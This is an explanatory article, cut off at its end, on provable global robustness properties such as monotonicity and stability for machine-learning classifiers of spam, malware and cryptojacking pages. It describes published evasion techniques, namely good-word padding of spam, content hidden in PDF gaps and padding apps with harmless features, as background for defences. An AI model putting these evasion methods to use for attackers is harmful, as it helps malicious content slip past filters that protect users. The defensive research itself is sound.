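# Global robustness guarantees for security classifiers: monotonicity, stability and related properties

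## Security classifiers and how attackers evade them

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as emails, web pages, documents, apps or user accounts into malicious and benign. Most now rely on machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program on thousands of labelled examples until its output mostly agrees with the labels. Attackers respond by altering what they send until the program classifies it as benign, which security researchers call evasion. Researchers usually measure resistance to evasion by attacking a sample of test inputs and counting how many get past. A global robustness guarantee is stronger because it is a proof that some statement about the classifier's output holds for every possible input, for example that adding content to a file can never make the file look less malicious. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness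 Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first method for training a classifier to satisfy several such guarantees at once. They tried it on spam accounts, spam links and "cryptojacking" pages, which mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers without permission.

### From an input to a decision

A classifier's only input is a list of numbers called the feature vector, x = [x₁, x₂, …, xₙ]. A separate program, the feature extractor, produces this list by measuring a fixed set of properties of the account or file. In the Twitter data of Chen and colleagues, each account's vector has 15 entries, including the account's age in days, its number of followers and the share of its tweets that contain links. An email's vector might have one entry per word in a large vocabulary, set to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not.

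Feature extraction discards a lot of information. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) examined Android malware detectors that record which of 10,000 chosen strings, such as permissions and function calls, occur in an app. In the year of data used for training, those 10,000 covered a median of 28% of the strings the extractor found in an app. Two apps that differ only in the other strings have identical feature vectors, so no classifier built on those vectors can tell them apart.

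The classifier is a function F that turns the vector x into a single number, the score F(x). A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so an input counts as malicious if F(x) ≥ 0 and benign otherwise. When a value between 0 and 1 is more convenient, the sigmoid function, g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. The converted value g(F(x)) is the classifier's confidence that the input is malicious.

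### Error rates when attacks are rare

The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, because more inputs of each kind score above it. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

A false positive rate of one or two per cent sounds harmless, and on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign inputs it is. Deployment is different. Take the ordinary spam-link classifier that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison, which had a true positive rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. Suppose that it checks a million links and that one in a thousand is malicious (an assumed figure, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy):

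- Of the 1,000 malicious links it catches 990.
- Of the 999,000 benign links it flags 1.5%, or 14,985.
- Only about 6% of its alarms are real.

If the false positive rate rises by one percentage point, to 2.5%, the classifier raises another 9,990 false alarms, roughly ten for every malicious link in the stream, and the share of its alarms that are real drops below 4%. On a balanced test set, more than 98% of the original classifier's alarms would have been right.

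Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that monitor networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits their performance. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) notes that malware experiments still assume people install malware far more often than they do in practice, and recommends discussing false positives in relation to how common benign inputs are. A classifier may therefore be very expensive to operate even if its robustness guarantee adds only one percentage point to the false positive rate.

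### Decision trees and boosted trees

Much of the work on global guarantees concerns classifiers made of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing a single feature with a cut-off, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. One tree is usually too crude, so gradient boosting adds up many. The training procedure fits a first tree, computes the direction in which each training example's score should move, fits a second tree to those corrections, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. An input's final score is the sum of the leaf values it reaches, one per tree.

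Here is a toy classifier for Twitter accounts with two trees and two features, the share of tweets with links and the number of followers. All the numbers are invented.

| Tree | Share of tweets with links | Followers | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.3 | below 1,500 | −0.4 |
| 1 | below 0.3 | 1,500 or more | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 or more | below 1,500 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 or more | 1,500 or more | +0.2 |
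| 2 | any | below 200 | +0.7 |
| 2 | below 0.6 | 200 or more | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 or more | 200 or more | +0.4 |

An account with 900 followers that puts links in 90% of its tweets gets +1.6 from the first tree and +0.4 from the second. The total is 2.0, which gives a confidence of about 0.88, so the classifier labels the account malicious.

The score moves in jumps. If the spammer cuts the share of links from 0.90 to 0.61, the score stays the same because no cut-off lies in between. Cutting it further to 0.59 lowers the score by 0.9. A tree ensemble has finitely many leaves, so it has finitely many distinct scores, however many inputs there are. This is a large part of why proofs about every input are feasible for such models.

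Real ensembles are bigger, though not always by much. For their ordinary baseline on the two Twitter tasks, Chen and colleagues used the XGBoost library to train ten trees of at most five questions each. A random forest is a related design in which each tree is trained independently on a different random sample of the examples, and the trees then vote.

### Good words in spam

The oldest evasion described here targets linear filters. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied two filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Each effectively gives every word a weight, positive if the word points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail, and labels a message spam if the sum exceeds a threshold. A spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and append negative-weight words until the sum falls below the threshold.

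The spammer's problem is finding those words. Random dictionary words backfired: so much spam was already padded with them that they had become a sign of spam. It worked much better to pick words that are frequent in news articles or Usenet posts and rare in a public archive of spam. With the best such list, 112 added words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past one filter and 149 past the other, without a single test message. (Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail.)

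An attacker who can send test messages does even better. The attacker starts with one message that passes the filter and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it through the filter is a good word. A longer version of the search ranks the good words by strength. After 60,000 to 70,000 test messages, 29 words sufficed against the first filter and 9 against the second.

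The second filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam than the first, but it was easier to beat with test messages because its training had given a few words very large weights. Good results on unaltered inputs are evidently a poor guide to performance under attack. Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. It restored the filters in their test, but the retraining data contained the same kind of attack that the filters then had to face. The remedy also depends on defenders retraining faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek assume and hope will happen.

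Inserting good words is the simplest case of an additive attack, in which the attacker adds benign-looking content and leaves the malicious content in place. Additions appeal to malware writers because deleting parts of a working program may break it. Herzog and colleagues describe the same weakness in current Android malware detectors, many of which still sum evidence feature by feature, so that enough benign features outweigh the malicious ones. In one well-known attack on such detectors, the attacker transplants pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one.

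### Content that a PDF reader skips

By 2014 this kind of attack had worked on a deployed malware detector. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 trees over 202 features. To save time, PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end for patterns such as keywords and author names, without interpreting the PDF format.

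A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where a trailer gives the position of a table of contents for the file's internal objects, and then jumps to that table. It ignores anything placed between the table and the trailer, but PDFrate does not. By using this gap, Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 features to any value and increase another 33.

The researchers took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, nearly all of which scored 100%. Knowing only the features, and not the training data or the type of model, they lowered the median score to about 33% with the better of their attacks. A separate analysis service confirmed that the exploits in the altered files still worked. PDFrate's designers had proposed adding examples of the expected attack to the training data as a defence. This worked against that exact attack, but accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

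The trick used against PDFrate still worked in 2020. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues got a malicious PDF past Gmail's classifier by inserting 12,188 objects into the part of the file that describes its pages.

### Changing the file and changing the vector

In these attacks, the attacker edits a real object, such as a message or a file, but the classifier's score depends only on the object's feature vector. Researchers call these two settings problem space and feature space. Vectors are much easier to compute with, so many attacks start in feature space. An algorithm finds a vector with a low score, and the attacker then tries to build a file with that vector. Šrndić and Laskov published one such attempt in detail, and a few of its features show what can go wrong.

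| Feature | Original file | Vector aimed at | File obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of author name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mentions of JavaScript | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| File size (bytes) | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Relative position of first form keyword | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The author name was 11 characters long because the algorithm had set separate targets for the numbers of letters, digits and other characters, and these added up to 11. The JavaScript mentions stayed because the method could only insert content. File size cannot be negative. The form keyword's relative position shifted towards the start because the file had grown, although the keyword itself was not edited.

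An attack on feature vectors can thus look far more dangerous than it is on real files. PDFrate's designers had warned of an attack that overwrites the most important features with typical benign values. It badly damaged detection when Šrndić and Laskov applied it to feature vectors, but it was ineffective when they tried to carry it out on real files. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat feature-space attacks as an upper bound on what an attacker can do. For a realistic test, they require that the attacker can make the change, the program still works, the result looks plausible, and the change survives preprocessing.

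Adding content to an input can lower some of its feature values. PDFrate tended to use only the last author field in a file, so inserting a second, shorter one cut the measured length of the author name from 10 to 3. A guarantee about increases in feature values would not cover that insertion, so it would not prove that all additions are harmless.

### Cheap and costly features

The same thing happens with spam accounts. Suppose the spammer from the toy example has posted 100 tweets, 90 of them with links. Adding 350 harmless tweets lowers the feature, the share of tweets with links, from 0.9 to 0.2 (90 of 450). The score falls from 2.0 to −0.9, so the classifier now labels the account benign, though every spam link is still there.

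The attacker can also gain followers, but in the toy classifier, going from 900 to 1,500 lowers the score only to 0.6, which is not enough, and real followers take time or money to get. Chen and colleagues, in the 2021 paper on global guarantees, base their definitions on this difference in difficulty. They call a feature low-cost if an attacker can set it to almost any value without significant time, effort or expense, and high-cost otherwise. Of the 15 account features, they count eight as low-cost, including the length of the profile description and the shares of tweets with links and with mentions of other users. Followers and account age are high-cost. For spam links, four of 25 features are low-cost, all related to the text and number of tweets. Most of the others describe the chain of redirects behind a link, which a single spammer does not control. For cryptojacking pages, one of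 seven features is low-cost. It records whether the page uses a hash function from a known list, and an attacker can evade it by renaming the function.

These labels are judgements about attackers and can go out of date. In the case of accounts, prices on an underground forum support them.

Leaving out the low-cost features would prevent attackers from gaining anything by faking them, but the classifier would then miss many more of the spammers who do not yet fake them. When Chen and colleagues trained a ten-tree spam-link classifier on only the high-cost features, it caught 79.9% of malicious links, compared with 99.0% for the baseline that used all 25 features.

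## Guarantees near test points and guarantees for every input

A defender who keeps easily faked features in a classifier needs to know how much an attacker can gain by faking them. A proof about this may give only a local guarantee, which covers all small changes to one input, such as a file in the test set. Most research on provable robustness has been about local guarantees, but Chen and colleagues argue that these are a poor fit for security.

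### The two definitions

Local robustness starts from a fixed input x, a way of measuring distance and a radius ε. A classifier is locally robust at x if

for all x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then x′ has the same label as x.

The bars stand for the distance between the two inputs, and only x′ varies. In the toy classifier for Twitter accounts, the account with 900 followers and links in 90% of its tweets scores 2.0, and it would get the same score with any link share from 0.85 to 0.95. The classifier is therefore locally robust at that account against changes of up to 0.05 in the link share. It is not locally robust at an otherwise identical account with a link share of 0.31, because a drop to 0.29 changes the label.

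In a global property the starting point varies too. Chen and colleagues define it as a statement that begins "for all x" or "for all x and x′" and concerns the classifier's outputs on those inputs. Their definition of stability, for example, is

for all x and x′ that differ only in feature j: |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

A counterexample to this is a pair of inputs anywhere in feature space, and neither has to resemble anything in the data.

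Fairness researchers make the same distinction. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), on training networks that treat similar people alike, notes that global fairness implies local fairness but not the reverse, and that global fairness is harder to verify because it covers the entire input space. In *REGLO*, a method for repairing trained networks, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat this kind of fairness as a special case of global robustness in which a person's sensitive attributes, such as age or gender, may change freely but the output may move only slightly. Stability has the same form, but the feature that may change freely is one that spammers can fake.

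### What "95% certified" means

Researchers usually report local robustness as a share of the test set. If a detector is 95% certified at radius ε, then for 95 of every 100 test inputs there is a proof that no change of size up to ε alters the label. The other five lack a proof, either because they are vulnerable or because the checking tool failed to prove that they are robust.

The figure does not mean that 95% of the labels are right, because a proof can also exist for a malicious file that the detector wrongly calls benign. Every small variation on that file is then classified as benign too. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, therefore report verified-robust accuracy, which counts an input only if its label is both correct and certified. The guarantee also does not cover larger changes. A spammer who replaces half of an account's tweets has probably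 made a change far outside the radius.

The figure also comes from a sample. Ideally a verifier would cover every neighbourhood that matters in use, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that these neighbourhoods have no formal description, so researchers often use the ones around test inputs. If deployed inputs resemble the test set, roughly 95% of them will have the same protection. An attacker, however, needs only one starting point among the remaining 5%, and can send the result to thousands of victims.

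### The argument from drift

Chen and colleagues' case for global properties has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A percentage measured on a test set carries over to deployment only if the deployed inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs.
2. In security they often do not. Researchers have repeatedly observed such drift in malware detection.
3. Attackers can also choose unusual inputs on purpose, including ones at which local robustness fails.
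4. A guarantee for deployment must therefore not depend on the data that the defender happened to collect.

The third premise would be enough without the second, since an attacker can look for weak starting points even when ordinary traffic never changes. Local robustness could still be useful despite this conclusion if a defender checked each input on arrival and accepted its label only if the classifier was locally robust there. Suppose an attacker changes a detected file by at most ε so that the classifier labels it benign. The new file fails the check because the original, which has a different label, is within ε of it. The check works for inputs from any distribution. The difficulty is deciding what to do with inputs that fail, which the discussion of abstention below covers.

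A global property still holds when the data drifts, because it is a mathematical fact about a fixed function F. Retraining produces a new function, which needs a new proof. In the toy classifier, changing the link share to any value moves the score by at most 2.9 for every possible account, including accounts unlike any seen so far.

The detection rate can still fall. Suppose spammers move to accounts with 2,000 followers and put links in half of their tweets. The toy classifier scores such an account at 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and labels it benign, even though the spammers were not trying to evade it. Stability and monotonicity constrain only how the scores of related inputs compare, so they do not require any malicious input to score highly. A classifier that scored everything at −1 would satisfy both and detect nothing. Global guarantees limit what an attacker gains by altering a detected input,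 but defenders still have to keep measuring the detection rate.

### Why a label cannot survive every small change

The obvious way to make local robustness global is to demand it everywhere: for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then x and x′ have the same label. Unfortunately, a classifier can satisfy this only by giving the same label to everything. The proof is short:

1. Take any two inputs a and b and draw a straight line between them. (The line lies inside the feature space if each feature can take any value in some range.)
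2. Mark points along the line so that each is within ε of the next. However small ε is, a finite number of points will do.
3. By assumption, a has the same label as the first point, the first point has the same label as the second, and so on as far as b.
4. So a and b have the same label. Since they could have been any two inputs, all inputs have the same label.

The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it applies to trees and neural networks alike. For example, the spammer with 900 followers could lower the account's link share from 0.90 to 0.20 in steps of 0.05. The toy classifier labels the account malicious down to 0.30 and benign at 0.25, so these two neighbours are a counterexample. Any classifier that labels the two ends differently must have such a pair along the path.

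In work on neural networks, Leino and colleagues write that only a degenerate model could be locally robust at every point. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this requirement "unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier". *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) allows a small exception for artificial functions whose outputs tie exactly across a strip of width ε, if either label is accepted inside the strip.

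Gaps in the feature space help only in part. If some features are categories, the distance between two categories may be larger than ε, and the chain of points cannot cross from one to the other. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fairness checkers that relied on this and compared only inputs with identical categories. But each combination of categories must then have a single label, so the continuous features cannot affect the decision. If emails are represented as lists of 0s and 1s and the attacker may change one word at a time, a series of one-word changes connects any two emails, so all emails must have the same label.

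A classifier can still be locally robust at every test input. Leino and colleagues prove that this requires only that test inputs with different labels lie more than 2ε apart. The unavoidable failures are near the border between the labels. Ordinary inputs may be rare there, but an attacker looking for the smallest change that works will end up there.

### Bounding the score

One way out is to limit the movement of the score and let the label change. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use the following definition, where N is one output of a network:

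for all y and ŷ in the input region: if ‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ ε, then |N(y) − N(ŷ)| ≤ δ.

Along a chain of 100 small steps, the output may now change by up to 100δ, so inputs on the chain can have different labels. If the threshold is zero, an input that scores above δ cannot be classified as benign after one change of size ε. Chen and colleagues' small neighbourhood property is a bound of this kind, with changes to each feature measured in units of that feature's standard deviation.

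A Lipschitz constant gives such a bound for every distance at once. It is a number K such that |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. If K is 2 and an input scores 3, no change smaller than 1.5 can bring the score down to zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with a known constant, emphasises how little computation this takes, because once K is known, one ordinary run of the network gives both the answer and its guaranteed radius. Tree ensembles have no such constant because their scores jump, but a limit on the size of the jumps can still hold.

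A bound is useful only if it is small compared with the scores. The toy classifier's bound of 2.9 for the link share protects no account, because the highest possible score is 2.3. (Accounts with fewer than 200 followers that score 2.3 would in fact remain above zero whatever their link share, but the bound is too loose to prove it.)

Getting tight bounds for large neural networks is still hard. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes a training method that enforces a global Lipschitz constant. The optimisation problem becomes too large for big networks, so the method replaces it with smaller, randomly chosen projections. Fukuda and colleagues tested their checker on 817 verification problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, and it solved more of them than the methods they compared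 it with. It can still fail to prove a true property because its bounds are approximate.

### Protecting only confident answers

Another way to avoid this problem is to protect only inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. Chen and colleagues do this for cheap changes to malicious inputs. Athavale and Bartocci's group applied their idea to neural networks in 2024. In this version, if an input has confidence above some threshold, every input within ε of it must have the same label. The chain argument then fails because a path from confidently malicious to confidently benign can pass through low-confidence inputs.

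Athavale and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often too strict and propose a weaker version, in which two neighbouring inputs must have the same label only if the classifier is confident about both. In their example, a classifier labels a dog photo "dog" with 95% confidence, then "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. The weaker version permits this because, they reason, a sensible operator would reject or inspect an answer at 60%. For a malware filter, the stricter version seems right unless somebody inspects the doubtful cases. Otherwise an attacker can turn a confident detection into a low-confidence "benign" and get through.

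Their tool can handle much larger networks than the 2024 method, which its developers had tested on at most 15 neurons. One new test case is a 500-neuron network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, each scaled to between −1 and 1. For changes of up to 0.01 in each reading, the tool proved the stricter property at a confidence threshold of 0.99 but ran out of time or memory at 0.9 and below. It proved the weaker property at 0.9 as well, and found a counterexample at 0.6. However, a change of 0.01 is half a per cent of a reading's range, whereas a spammer can set a low-cost feature to almost any value.

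### Declining to answer

Leino and colleagues keep the demand on labels but let the classifier abstain. They add an extra class, written ⊥, and require that

for all x₁ and x₂: if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, then x₁ and x₂ have the same label, or at least one of them has the label ⊥.

Strips of ⊥ now separate the ordinary classes, and each strip is at least ε wide.

The network computes the score for ⊥ from its other scores. Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score yᵢ of class i. A change of size ε can lower the winner's score by at most Kⱼε and raise a rival's by at most Kᵢε. So the network sets

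y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all rivals i,

and abstains if this exceeds yⱼ. Suppose that "malicious" scores 3, "benign" scores 1 and both constants are 2. For ε = 0.3, y⊥ is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the answer is "malicious". For ε = 0.6 it is 3.4, and the network abstains.

An answer other than ⊥ shows that the original network is locally robust at that input. Leino and colleagues run this test with radius ε/2 to get the global property for distance ε. This radius is enough because if two inputs within ε of each other passed the test with different labels, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of each and would need both labels.

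A network that always abstains satisfies the definition. Training discourages this because ⊥ is never the correct answer for a training example, so every abstention counts as an error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was right on 77.0% of images without the abstention test. With the test, it gave correct, certified answers on 58.4% of images and abstained on the 18.6% that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. An ordinarily trained network was right on 85.7%, but the method could certify none of its answers.

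A security system needs a rule for inputs on which the classifier abstains. If it lets them through, attackers will try to cause abstentions (⊥). If it blocks them, the benign ones become false alarms. Sending them to analysts is safer, but abstaining on 1% of a million links leaves 10,000 to inspect. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) finds the same tension in theory for a different classifier, where a setting that makes the classifier more likely to withstand an attack also makes it answer "don't know" more often.

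The code can also be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*) showed that attackers could exploit earlier certification programs for such networks, because the programs certified some answers that were not robust. One cause was power iteration, which estimates Lipschitz constants by repeated approximation and does not guarantee a true upper bound. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved it correct.

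### Changes in one direction only

The collapse proof needs reversible steps, but an attacker who may only add content cannot undo an addition. Under monotonicity, adding content never lowers the score, so an input classified as malicious stays that way. A benign file a therefore cannot contain everything in a malicious file b. Any path from b to a must remove content at some step, and monotonicity allows the score to fall at that step.

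A simple example is a detector that flags every file with at least one function call from a blocklist. It flags some files and not others, but adding content of any size to a flagged file will never clear it. The guarantee therefore has no radius ε.

The conclusion must also be one-way. If adding content could never change the label, the classifier would again have only one label. For any two files a and b, a third file whose features each take the larger of the two values can be reached from either by additions, so a and b must both share its label. A monotone classifier avoids this because a benign input may become malicious as it grows.

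### Training on the local version

Training for the local version of a property might also produce the global one. Chen and colleagues tested this with DL2, which converts a logical statement into a penalty for a neural network. DL2 uses adversarial training, which searches for changes to the training examples that violate the statement, then adjusts the network to reduce the violations. The search takes 50 small steps, each in a direction that increases the violation. For testing, they also restarted the search from ten random points.

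They trained 13 networks, each for one property. The table gives the number of networks for which the search found a counterexample to that property.

| Task | Networks | Counterexample found | Search failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking pages | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Spam accounts | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Spam links | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All four spam-link networks also violated every other property that Chen and colleagues specified for that task. Two other networks were each trained for all of their task's properties at once. The cryptojacking network violated all four of its properties, and the spam-account network violated four of its five.

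Where the search found no counterexample, Chen and colleagues record the result as unknown, since a stronger search might still find one. A counterexample refutes the global guarantee, but it does not show how common violations are or whether anyone could build a real account or link with those features. The experiment therefore does not measure how easy the networks are to evade in practice. The violations were not apparent from the networks' ordinary performance. The spam-link networks caught between 98.9% and 99.5% of malicious links, at least as many as the same kind of network without DL2.

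This result is not surprising, because DL2 searches only around training examples, so even a penalty of zero there would leave the rest of the feature space unchecked. Fu and colleagues also point out that training may not bring the penalty to zero. Chen and colleagues cite ART, a training method that would guarantee a global property at zero penalty but never reached zero in its developers' experiments. Fu and colleagues instead repair the network after training. They prove that if two inputs violate a bound on the output, the output must change steeply somewhere between them. Their method searches for these steep regions and adjusts the last layer of weights until none violates the bound. For networks made of linear pieces, they claim that the method always finds a repair if one exists. Such a network can have a very large number of pieces, although they say that far fewer usually violate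 the property.

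## Monotonicity: adding content never lowers the score

Monotonicity guarantees that an attacker cannot lower a classifier's score by only adding content to the input. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018) proposed it as a defence for malware detectors, though it reduced the detection rate by about 13%. The guarantee requires that the score never falls when features rise, and that adding content never makes a feature fall. The second requirement applies to the feature extractor and causes most of the difficulties below.

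### One feature or several

Chen and colleagues (2021) define monotonicity one feature at a time. A classifier is monotonically increasing in feature j if

for all x and x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′).

For a decreasing feature, the conclusion is F(x) ≥ F(x′) instead.

The defender chooses whether the score rises or falls with each feature, based on what looks suspicious or what costs the attacker money. Chen and colleagues require the score of a Twitter account to fall as its followers increase and to rise with the length of its user name, because followers and short names are both expensive. On the underground forum they studied, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts with longer names. A spammer therefore has to pay to lower the score through either feature.

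An ordinarily trained classifier can easily violate monotonicity. Cryptojacking pages tend to run several web workers (background threads in the browser), so more workers should mean a higher score. But in a small worked example from Chen and colleagues, a classifier gives a page with one worker a higher score than an otherwise identical page with three. The owner of the first page can therefore lower its score by starting two more workers, though the example does not prove that this would be enough to escape detection.

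Real edits usually change several features at once. The notation x ≤ x′ means that every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. In their work on PDF malware, Chen and colleagues state monotonicity in a joint form, which requires F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. For a classifier that is increasing in every feature, the joint form follows from the one-feature form, because raising the features of x to their values in x′ one at a time never lowers the score. The same argument covers decreasing features if the defender first multiplies them by −1.

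Some of the intermediate vectors may be impossible. Suppose an account's share of tweets with links rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and its share of tweets with unique links rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the second feature changes first, the intermediate vector has a unique-link share of 0.3 but a link share of only 0.2, which no account could have. Monotonicity on realistic vectors alone would not be enough, but the definition covers every vector, so the argument still works.

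If only some features have a direction, the guarantee covers joint changes to those features while all the others stay fixed. Chen and colleagues gave a direction to all seven features of cryptojacking pages but to only six of the 15 account features. An edit that also changes one of the other nine account features can lower the score.

### Padding a malicious app

The following two detectors for phone apps use five yes-or-no features. Each begins with a starting value, adds the weight of every feature the app has, and flags the app if the total is at least zero. All the numbers are invented.

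| | Unconstrained detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Sends texts to premium-rate numbers | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Reads the contact list | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Shows a calendar | −0.8 | 0 |
| Uses a map library | −0.7 | 0 |
| Has a settings screen | −0.9 | 0 |

A malicious app with only the first two features scores 2.0 on the unconstrained detector and 1.5 on the monotone one, so both flag it. Its author then adds a calendar, a map and a settings screen. The unconstrained score drops by 2.4 to −0.4, so that detector no longer flags the app. The monotone score stays at 1.5, and nothing else the author adds can lower it.

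A legitimate ticketing app might charge customers by text message, read their contacts and have all three harmless features. The unconstrained detector scores it −0.4 and correctly lets it through, while the monotone detector wrongly flags it. The padded malware has the same feature vector, so any detector that catches the malware must also flag the legitimate app. A monotone detector can never treat the presence of a feature as evidence that an app is harmless. This is a serious drawback if harmless features are most of what distinguishes legitimate apps from malicious ones.

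### From feature vectors to programs

The example assumes that adding code can only switch features on. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) turns this assumption into an explicit condition. It starts with the programs themselves and a set M of transformations available to the attacker, such as adding a section to a Windows executable. P ≼ P′ means that the attacker can turn program P into program P′ by a sequence of transformations in M. The sequence may be empty, so P ≼ P always holds. Given two different programs, the attacker may be able to turn neither into the other, or each into the other.

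Let φ stand for the feature extractor, or feature mapping. With the threshold at zero, a detector is robust against M if

for all P and P′ with P ≼ P′: if F(φ(P)) ≥ 0, then F(φ(P′)) ≥ 0.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that two conditions together are sufficient:

- The feature mapping respects the order: if P ≼ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
- The classifier is monotone: if x ≤ x′, then F(x) ≤ F(x′).

The proof combines them. If the attacker can turn P into P′, no feature decreases, so the score does not decrease and a flagged program stays flagged. The guarantee again has no radius limiting the size of the change. This suits malware, because nobody checks whether a malicious program's bytes still look natural.

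A verifier that examines only F can establish the second condition but not the first, which depends on the extractor's code and on what attackers can do. The first condition also requires every feature to stay the same under any change that the attacker can reverse, such as renaming a function. If the attacker can turn P into P′ and back again, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) and φ(P′) ≤ φ(P), so the two vectors must be equal.

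One of two ways to get a mapping that respects the order is to choose the features by hand. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features whose values are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, including the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They reason that criminals who buy ready-made malware often lack the source code. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker has the source code and can remove imports.

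The other way is to learn features that never decrease when content is added. Herzog and colleagues treat an Android app as a set of text strings. A neural network turns each string into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest number in each position across all the strings. Adding a string can never lower these maximums, though it could lower a sum.

Herzog and colleagues also tested a network that meets only the second condition. Its first layer adds up contributions of either sign, and its output layer has non-negative weights. The strongest attack, which adds pieces of harmless apps, still got essentially all of the detected malware past this network. The same attack never succeeded when every layer had non-negative weights.

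Gimenez and colleagues' own test of their 40 features is less informative about the theorem. They ran eight automated attacks, each for up to 60 seconds, on 200 malware samples that the detector had correctly flagged. No attack succeeded against the monotone neural network, the monotone boosted trees or an ordinary neural network on the same features. Against ordinary boosted trees, the attacks failed on 99% of the samples. The choice of features was therefore enough to defeat nearly all of these attacks. Monotonicity adds a proof that covers other attacks on the list M, but both monotone models were much worse at telling malware from harmless programs.

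### Is every robust detector monotone?

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, which they take to show that monotone classifiers are more than one defence among many. For any robust detector there are functions g and h such that

F(φ(P)) = F(h(g(φ(P)))) for every program P,

and F∘h, which applies h and then F, is monotone. Here g is a post-processing step that turns the original features into new ones, and F∘h is a monotone classifier that uses the new features. They conclude that a monotone detector with the right post-processing can perform as well as any robust detector.

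This is true, but it gives little guidance on how to build a robust detector. Let g be F itself, so that each program has a single new feature, its score. Let h return any feature vector with that score. Then F∘h maps every score to itself, so it is monotone and the equation holds. However, a defender must already have the robust detector to compute the new feature. The construction also works for the unconstrained app detector in the table, which is not robust at all.

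The proof also uses robustness to conclude that the attacker's transformations never lower the new feature. This step has a gap, because it requires that the transformations never lower the score, whereas the definition of robustness concerns only the decision. Suppose padding can lower a malicious program's score from 3 to 1 but no further, and a score of 1 is still classified as malicious. The detector is robust by the definition, although its score is not monotone.

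Using the decision itself as the new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, easily closes the gap, because no allowed transformation changes a 1 into a 0 in a robust detector. But this only restates the definition of robustness. Herzog and colleagues cite the result as showing that a score that never falls is both necessary and sufficient for resisting additions. Resistance requires only that the decision never change from malicious to benign. For example, the strongest insertion property in Chen and colleagues' PDF work protects malicious files and places no condition on how the scores of benign files change.

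*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a more useful converse, using university admissions as its setting. Applicants may take either or both of two tests and report only the results that help them. If a college accepts applicants who report one high score and nothing else, it will also accept those who hide a low score on the other test. The paper calls a classifier truthful if hiding a result never helps the applicant. Reporting more results to such a classifier never lowers the outcome, which is monotonicity in a different setting.

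They show that every classifier has a truthful equivalent, which gives each applicant the best outcome that the applicant could have obtained by hiding results. The same construction works for malware. Give each program the lowest score that the attacker could reach from it:

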